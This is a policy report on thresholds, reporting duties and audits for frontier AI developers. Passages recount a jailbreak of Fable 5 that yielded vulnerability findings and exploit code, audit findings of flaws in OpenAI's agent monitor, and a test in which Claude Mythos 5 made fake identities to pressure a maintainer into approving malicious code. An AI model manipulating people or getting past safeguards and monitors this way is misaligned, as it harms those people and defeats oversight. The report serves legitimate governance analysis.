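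Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute relative to what the model learns. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculates that a model can learn up to about 16 bits of information from each token in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it may generate thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. Developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning will therefore still need many chips, which supports Heim and Koessler's case. They will also need to keep a running total of the compute used on each model, because a model that finished pretraining below a threshold could cross it months later.

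A training compute threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer questions, though using more can improve the answers. On AIME, a high school mathematics competition, reasoning models typically go from about 20 to 80 percent correct when they get 100 times as much compute per question. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists this extra compute as a way around a threshold, along with fine-tuning and reusing existing models. It still accepts that laws rely on compute because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Counting inference compute instead would work poorly because it would mostly identify popular products. It would make more sense to test reported models with as much compute per answer as a determined user could afford.

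Distillation is the hardest case for a compute threshold. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, another Chinese company. Even with a generous estimate of 10,000 tokens per example and two passes through the data, this took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what Alibaba had used to train the original. The distilled model scored 72.6 percent on AIME, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek instead gave the same kind of model extensive reinforcement learning. Any threshold high enough to leave out ordinary companies would miss a distilled model this small.

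Compute is still a fairly good way to identify frontier companies, because the strongest new models come from developers with enormous clusters. It is much less useful for deciding which individual models are dangerous. A law could therefore use compute to identify developers and then require each one to report its most capable models, whatever their size. This rule would cover a small model that a large developer distilled from its own flagship, but not one that an outsider distilled from the same flagship through a customer account, so regulators would still need a power like the European Commission's to designate a model below the threshold.

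### Other ways to choose

| Test | Who it wrongly covers | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers of old or inefficient models that small ones now beat | Developers of efficient or distilled models |
| Company revenue | Large companies that do only routine AI work | Well-funded laboratories without a product |
| Spending on AI research | Companies with costly but narrow projects, such as driverless cars | Developers that build cheaply on other people's models |
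| Measured capability | Developers whose models saw the test questions in training | Developers of models that nobody has tested, or that hide what they can do |
| Risk of use | Sellers of simple software in sensitive fields, such as a program that sorts job applications | Developers of general models with no declared use |

Revenue is easy to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but it has little to do with danger. Safe Superintelligence, an American AI company, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. California avoids the worst errors by using revenue only in combination with compute. This exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that had not yet started selling products.

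In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan favor regulating companies instead of individual models, with spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A spending test covers experiments, salaries and reinforcement learning, and a developer can't escape it by splitting one large training run into several. But an accountant would have to decide which costs count as AI research, and companies would have a reason to classify research costs as something else.

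Governments worry about capability, but if a capability test decides which models must be reported, nobody knows whether the law applies until a model has been built and tested. Tests also become outdated. When MMLU, a broad exam for language models, was released in 2020, the best model scored 43.9 percent. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023 and that the practical maximum is about 93 percent because some of the questions contain errors. A law written in 2021 with a trigger of 85 percent would have worked for GPT-4 but become useless soon afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that newer and more relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Capability tests are better suited to the second step, after compute or spending has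 been used to identify the companies that must run them.

Deciding which models must be reported by how they are used suits harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair hiring decisions. It works poorly for early warning, because a frontier model has no fixed use and may first do something dangerous inside the company that built it.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's answer

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, based on how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, so developers should compare their models on that. The score is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss:

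log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69. On text from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposed industry agreement to pace development, developers would promise not to pass limits based on this score and other measurements until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. A government could use the same score to decide which models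 must be reported.

Unlike compute, log-perplexity reflects better algorithms. A developer that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the operations might fall below a compute threshold, but the model's score would not change. The measure also showed a recent acceleration that matters to regulators. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. Some of the acceleration could be measurement error, since OpenAI admits it had little text to test on.

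The most serious weakness of log-perplexity is that it leaves out everything after pretraining. OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026), although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A trigger set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 could have missed most of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025.

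Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average score per token. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the second will score 0.77 when the first scores 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, and an independent body could test every model on the same private text.

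Cheating would be harder to prevent, because a company can easily make its model predict badly, and a bad score would help it stay under the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any word containing one, so its log-perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. A company can also understate its compute, but its chips and electricity bill leave evidence that an outsider can check.

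Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates the first problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic instead tracks how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. These figures are closer to what a government would want to know, but each depends on definitions the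 company chooses.

Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit is worth adopting if a reasonable third party judges compliance. One of their main worries is that companies would store up better training methods under the limit, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. This hardly applies to a reporting rule, which doesn't stop anyone from training.

The problem of missed models does apply, so log-perplexity would be more useful as an item in the reports than as the test for who must file them. Developers already covered because of their compute could report it for each new model, always measured on the same text. A regulator could then see a sudden acceleration in one company's progress, even if its scores were not comparable with other companies' scores.

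## What developers must report to governments, and when

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a company to tell the government that it is training a frontier model. Such a rule existed for a little over a year, until January 2025. American developers now report to California and, if they sell in Europe, to the European Commission. New York will require reports starting in January 2027. The federal government relies on voluntary reviews, but in June 2026 its use of export controls also took two models offline within hours.

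### The federal duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model above the order's compute threshold. The companies had to describe how they protected the training run from theft, who held the weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do harmful things (red-teaming). Anyone who acquired a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

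The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. One section lets the government demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can meet the country's defense needs. Refusing to comply can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine was trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, but the prison term might have been a stronger deterrent for its executives. The act keeps the information confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. Some critics doubted that a law about industrial capacity could be used to require regular reports on AI safety tests, and no court settled the question before the order ended.

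Commerce began collecting information in early 2024, and that September BIS proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. They would also have reported clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second if the internal network was faster than 300 gigabits per second, three times the executive order's threshold. The reports would have covered activity planned for the next six months, and companies would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions from BIS. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

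The draft rule would have sent reports on both models and clusters to the agency that controls chip exports. An official who saw a cluster big enough for frontier training, but no report of a training run, could have asked what the cluster was being used for. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never issued a final rule. The European, Californian, New York and Chinese laws on AI models don't require owners to report their clusters, so nobody can make that comparison using only the reports filed under those laws.

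### Europe, California, New York and China

| Law | Who reports | Who receives the reports | Deadline for serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large companies | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
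| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Mainly large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI measures | Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public | The Cyberspace Administration of China | None specific to frontier models | Depends on which other law the company broke |

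The European duties have applied since August 2, 2025. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Companies reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them, under its guidelines, to estimate the compute before the run starts, which means the notice can arrive before the model exists. The developer must also keep technical documentation on the model's design, training data, compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but its staff must protect trade secrets in the files.

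A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 contains much of the detail. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce severe risks. They also send a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. For incident reports, the code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that start when the developer learns its model was involved: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Most of the leading Western developers signed. Meta declined, so it has to show the Commission some other way that it complies with the law.

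Since August 2, 2026, a year after these rules took effect, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines, including for false answers to a formal request. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

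California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and every covered developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Covered developers must also report "critical safety incidents" confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send the same office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

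The public can't get these reports through a records request, but the office may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027 it will also publish an anonymized annual summary. SB 53 also requires smaller developers to report incidents, but it fines only large developers for failing to do so.

California's SB 53 defines an incident in a way that leaves out some events a government would want to know about. The theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi and twelve coauthors, describes SB 53 as a way to gather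 evidence for later policy and says California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A warning about a theft would be most useful before anyone is hurt, so the injury requirement seems a poor choice for a law with that purpose.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments followed in March 2026. The amended act copies most of California's duties and definitions, including the injury requirement and the summaries on internal use. Its main additions are the shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the new office, with which large developers must file a statement naming their owners. The 72 hours begin when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait to finish a long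 internal investigation before reporting.

China's system is closer to a license to launch a product. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public an AI service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. Companies submit their own test results, and a technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions. The tests focus on political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms much more than on weapons or loss of control. Officials publish the names of approved services, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024. If a company doesn't comply, officials can warn it or suspend its service. The measures have no compute threshold, so they cover many small chatbots, but they exempt a frontier model that its developer doesn't offer to the public.

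### The voluntary federal review

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose which partners get it early. A draft in May had set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

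The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities, so a developer can't determine on its own whether its model qualifies. The benchmark could miss a model that is very good at biology but mediocre at hacking. The order requires agencies to protect the developer's secrets. It sets no penalty for not taking part, and this part of the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance.

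Early access can still be more informative than a written report, because government testers can try things that the developer didn't think of. But a developer with a worrying model has the most reason to avoid the review, and 30 days is a short time to test a complicated system and fix what the testers find.

### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Ten days after the order, the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for cyberdefense.

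On the afternoon of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to provide either model to any foreign person, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Fortune (2026) reports that the requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. The order took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter.

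The government acted because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to get Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns.

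In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers very little they didn't already have. However, Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and Rasser wrote in late July that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

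On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it dropped the license requirement for both models. The public got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

The license requirement ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work toward a voluntary industry standard. The shutdown therefore led to a new reporting arrangement, but it covers only one company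 and has no published deadlines or fines.

### What the shutdown showed about federal powers

The episode showed that the government could stop a model much more easily than it could require reports about one. The government used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the rules on "deemed exports", which treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. It is unclear whether these rules cover someone who only sends questions to a model. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves the country when a foreign user prompts a model on American servers.

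Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive went beyond the government's legal authority. Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week later, and Rasser still considered the law unsettled in July. The directive worked because Anthropic obeyed it, so its success is little guide to whether it would have survived in court. But a company that ignored it would have risked export penalties while waiting for a ruling, so officials could probably use the same method again. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

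More reporting before release might not have prevented the shutdown. Anthropic says it tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. Another company then found a weakness, and a cabinet secretary learned of it through that company's chief executive. California's law would not have required a report of the weakness, because a jailbreak that has hurt nobody isn't a critical safety incident under that law.

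Officials also had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A government could use these scores to require reports of only serious jailbreaks.

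Rasser would go further and create a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models, with legal powers for emergencies and protection from industry and political pressure. Rasser notes that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, so some people would see the June order as retaliation. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set by statute.

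### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for such a process is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It turns one part of their broader Great American AI Act draft into a separate bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

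The bill would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report on each new model it releases and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Unlike California's law, the bill counts stolen weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody is hurt.

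Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years would also have to publish a safety framework, hire outside auditors and register every year, naming their major owners. Every three months, they would have to send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use. A developer could propose a different schedule, but Commerce would have to agree. Under California's law, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule and only has to inform the state.

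The bill's sponsors say that tying duties to AI spending spares smaller companies, according to a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. But the bill's revenue test, like California's, would exempt a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell from the heavier duties, which in this bill are registration and the summaries on internal use.

Developers could face fines of up to $1 million for each day they violate the reporting rules. The fine for developing a model without registering would be $10,000 a day, which is probably too little to deter a company of this size. Within Commerce, only staff with a specific need could read the reports. State attorneys general could also request the reports and sue developers that broke the rules. The bill exempts assessments by licensed verifiers from public records requests but has no similar clause for incident reports, so Commerce would have to rely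 on general exemptions for trade secrets and security to withhold those reports.

In return, states could no longer enforce their own rules on frontier developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. The sponsors' earlier draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In December 2025, the administration issued an order about preempting state AI laws, as Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* notes, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The exchange looks good for monitoring incidents, because the federal definition is broader and the deadlines are at least as short. But if Commerce neglected the reports, no state could enforce its own rules instead.

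The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could last up to 45 days. The developer would receive an explanation and the conditions for lifting the order, but until the secretary made the order final, the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask for a hearing, but a decision might take 30 days from the request, so a shutdown as long as the one in June could end before anyone ruled on it.

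The bill's main improvement on what happened in June is that it would require the government to give reasons. If Anthropic was right that older public models could do the same things, the government would have struggled to show a catastrophic risk. The bill would also forbid officials from using other laws to restrict a model because of such a risk. They might still use export controls for other reasons, for example to deny a model to a particular country without claiming that a catastrophe was imminent.

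### One model, from training to an incident

This example uses a hypothetical Californian company that has $2 billion in annual revenue and has spent $5 billion on AI over three years. It has signed the EU's code and sells in New York and Europe. In 2027 it trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column assumes that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced and that all its duties already apply. The Act would not change the European duties.

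| Date in 2027 | Event | Reports under current rules | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 18 | The company estimates the run's compute | Notice to the European Commission by February 1 | No report on the run |
| February 1 | Training starts | None | None |
| June 1 | Training ends, and engineers start using the model | Summary of internal risks to California and New York by June 30 | Summary to Commerce by June 30 |
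| August 2 | Outside release is 30 days away | Federal testers get access if the company volunteers | Same |
| September 1 | American partners start using the model in their work | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| September 15 | The model goes on sale, including in Europe | Risk report to the AI Office and a public summary of the training data | No new report |
| November 3 | The company learns that an intruder has copied the weights | AI Office by November 8 | Commerce by November 6 |
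| November 20 | Criminals use the copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies | Law enforcement by November 21 if more lives are in danger, New York by November 23, AI Office by November 30, California by December 5 | Law enforcement by November 21 if more lives are in danger |

The summary dates assume that the company reports at the end of each calendar quarter, with another summary due on September 30.

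Under current rules, the only government the company must notify before training is the EU. It doesn't have to tell any American government about the run until the model is finished, whereas the 2024 draft rule would have required it to notify BIS up to six months before the start. The company must report the theft to the EU's AI Office within five days, but California might not receive a report until 32 days after the company discovered the theft, even though the company is based there.

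### Models used only inside a company

Most of the entries in the table would not apply if the company never released this model. The transparency report is due when outsiders start using a model, and the federal review depends on a planned release. The EU's main duties start when a model goes on the market, and its law exempts research and development before then. A model that a company uses only for internal work can fall outside the EU law entirely, and China's measures don't cover it either.

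The only remaining reports are the quarterly summaries in California and New York. In the example, engineers work with the model for 62 days before federal testers could see it, or for 92 days before the transparency report if the company declines the review. The June 30 summary falls within that period, but the law requires the company only to summarize its own risk assessment. If the company has not finished assessing the new model, the summary may contain very little about it. Neither state requires the company to report when it starts using a model, which tasks it gives the model, or how much access the model has to the company's computers.

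The timing of reports matters most when a company uses one model to build the next. Ziosi and coauthors say California will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which could make progress much faster. A government that waits for release reports might then learn about a model only after the company has used it to help build its successor.

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a plan under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The plan would let the federal government see more of this work while Jay Clayton's federal task force shapes its relationship with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The plan has no legal force, but it covers a subject that release reports mostly omit. Anthropic already measures its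 own use of AI in research, so at least one company has data it could report.

The FRONTIER Act would close part of the gap. Its incident rules cover models that a company uses only internally, and outside verifiers would examine internal use at the largest developers. But the quarterly summaries would not cover laboratories without revenue, which are the most likely to keep their best models to themselves. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

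A better rule would require companies to file a short confidential report whenever they start using a new frontier model internally, perhaps within two weeks. The report could give the model's training compute, the first test results, the work the model does and the limits on its access. Quarterly updates could cover how much of the company's research the model carries out. Companies would reasonably worry about leaks, since a rival could learn a lot from a list of unreleased models. To reduce this risk, the report could leave out training methods and model weights, and a small office could keep it on computers not connected to the internet.

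## Checking that developers' reports are true

Companies write nearly all of these reports about themselves. The developer chooses the tests, runs them, keeps the records and drafts the summary. An official who sees only the summary can check whether it arrived on time and covers the required topics, but not whether it is true.

Careless or flattering summaries are more likely than outright lies and probably a bigger problem. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and several engineers would usually know about a lie. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic's summary of a survey of its staff about their use of its models had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but agreed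 with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. A regulator with only the report could not have noticed the miscount.

### California's first year under SB 53

Ziosi and coauthors call the law's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then check those claims. The law relies much more on trust than on verification, because it doesn't require an outside audit. A company only has to disclose the extent to which it involved outside evaluators.

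After a year, anyone can compare the companies' safety frameworks with their reports on released models. But outsiders can't tell whether engineers inside a company followed its framework. They also can't count the confidential incident reports, at least until the state publishes its first summary in 2027.

The Carnegie paper recommends that California build up its capacity to assess developers, which would mean having more people and organizations able to do the work. It also treats the required level of detail in the frameworks as an open question. Detail matters a great deal for verification because an auditor can rarely show that a company broke a promise to do "appropriate" testing. If the company instead promises to finish a named test before any employee uses the model, the auditor can easily check by comparing the date the test was finished with the date an employee first used the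 model.

Few people are qualified for this work, and they move between the institutions involved. One of the paper's contributors now works at the state office that receives the incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI. A strict rule against recent ties to developers would exclude many of the people who know what to look for.

### Outside audits and internal records

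An auditor compares a company's claims with its records, such as training logs, test results, staff messages and lists of who can access the model weights. This can reveal a test that nobody ran, a model missing from the company's report, or a safeguard that was never put in place. Auditors can also try to defeat the safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal AI agents as of July 21, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. An audit covers a company on certain dates, so someone has to return later to check the fixes.

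Access varies widely, even between the same two organizations. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to evaluate it before release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation is useful as a second opinion on Anthropic's figures, but METR would have had little chance of finding a problem that Anthropic wanted to hide.

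Internal records can also be poor evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to explain how it had arrived at the 4x figure and suggested that a third party should ideally run such surveys. In October, Anthropic employees who answered informal polls with emoji reactions reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR saw the polls and gave them very little weight.

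Deep access makes the auditor a target for spies. In March 2026, attackers stole from METR a key for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its largest investigation of Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

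Anthropic gave METR data on each stage of training and the compute it used, along with forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a METR statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance. METR was therefore checking Anthropic's records against each other and against what Anthropic's staff told it.

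Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent interval for that figure was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

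The unreleased models made a real difference to this result. The internal scores make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue this. A regulator who relied on release reports would also have lacked the internal scores.

But readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, acknowledged that the redactions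 made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious because a public recipe for faster AI research could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. Keeping such information private also helps Anthropic commercially, since it has competitors. METR had the valuable right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they mattered to its findings, but it could not overrule them. Some forecasters have already relied heavily on METR's estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites it in moving forecasts for fully automated AI research forward to 2027.

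METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a regulator with legal powers could have insisted that it continue.

### What Anthropic's own report left out

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. But according to Brinsa, Anthropic told METR that its central estimate was just under two, and that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

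The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it.

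Anthropic's August sentence was arguably true, since the company's best estimate was 1.97, just below 2. But the uncertainty range ran from 1.3 to 3, too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a fair summary would have included that. An auditor who checked only whether statements were accurate might have passed the sentence. Financial auditors have to ask whether accounts give a fair picture overall, and auditors of risk reports need the same standard.

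### Testing by government institutes

Government testers can learn more about what a model can do by examining it than by reading any summary. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is mainly responsible for this testing. In May 2026 it signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CGTN (2026) reports that the partnerships build on Biden-era agreements that officials had renegotiated.

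Tests can catch a developer that understates a dangerous ability or overstates a safeguard. They can also reveal behavior the developer didn't know about. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but the incident shows that tests need careful containment.

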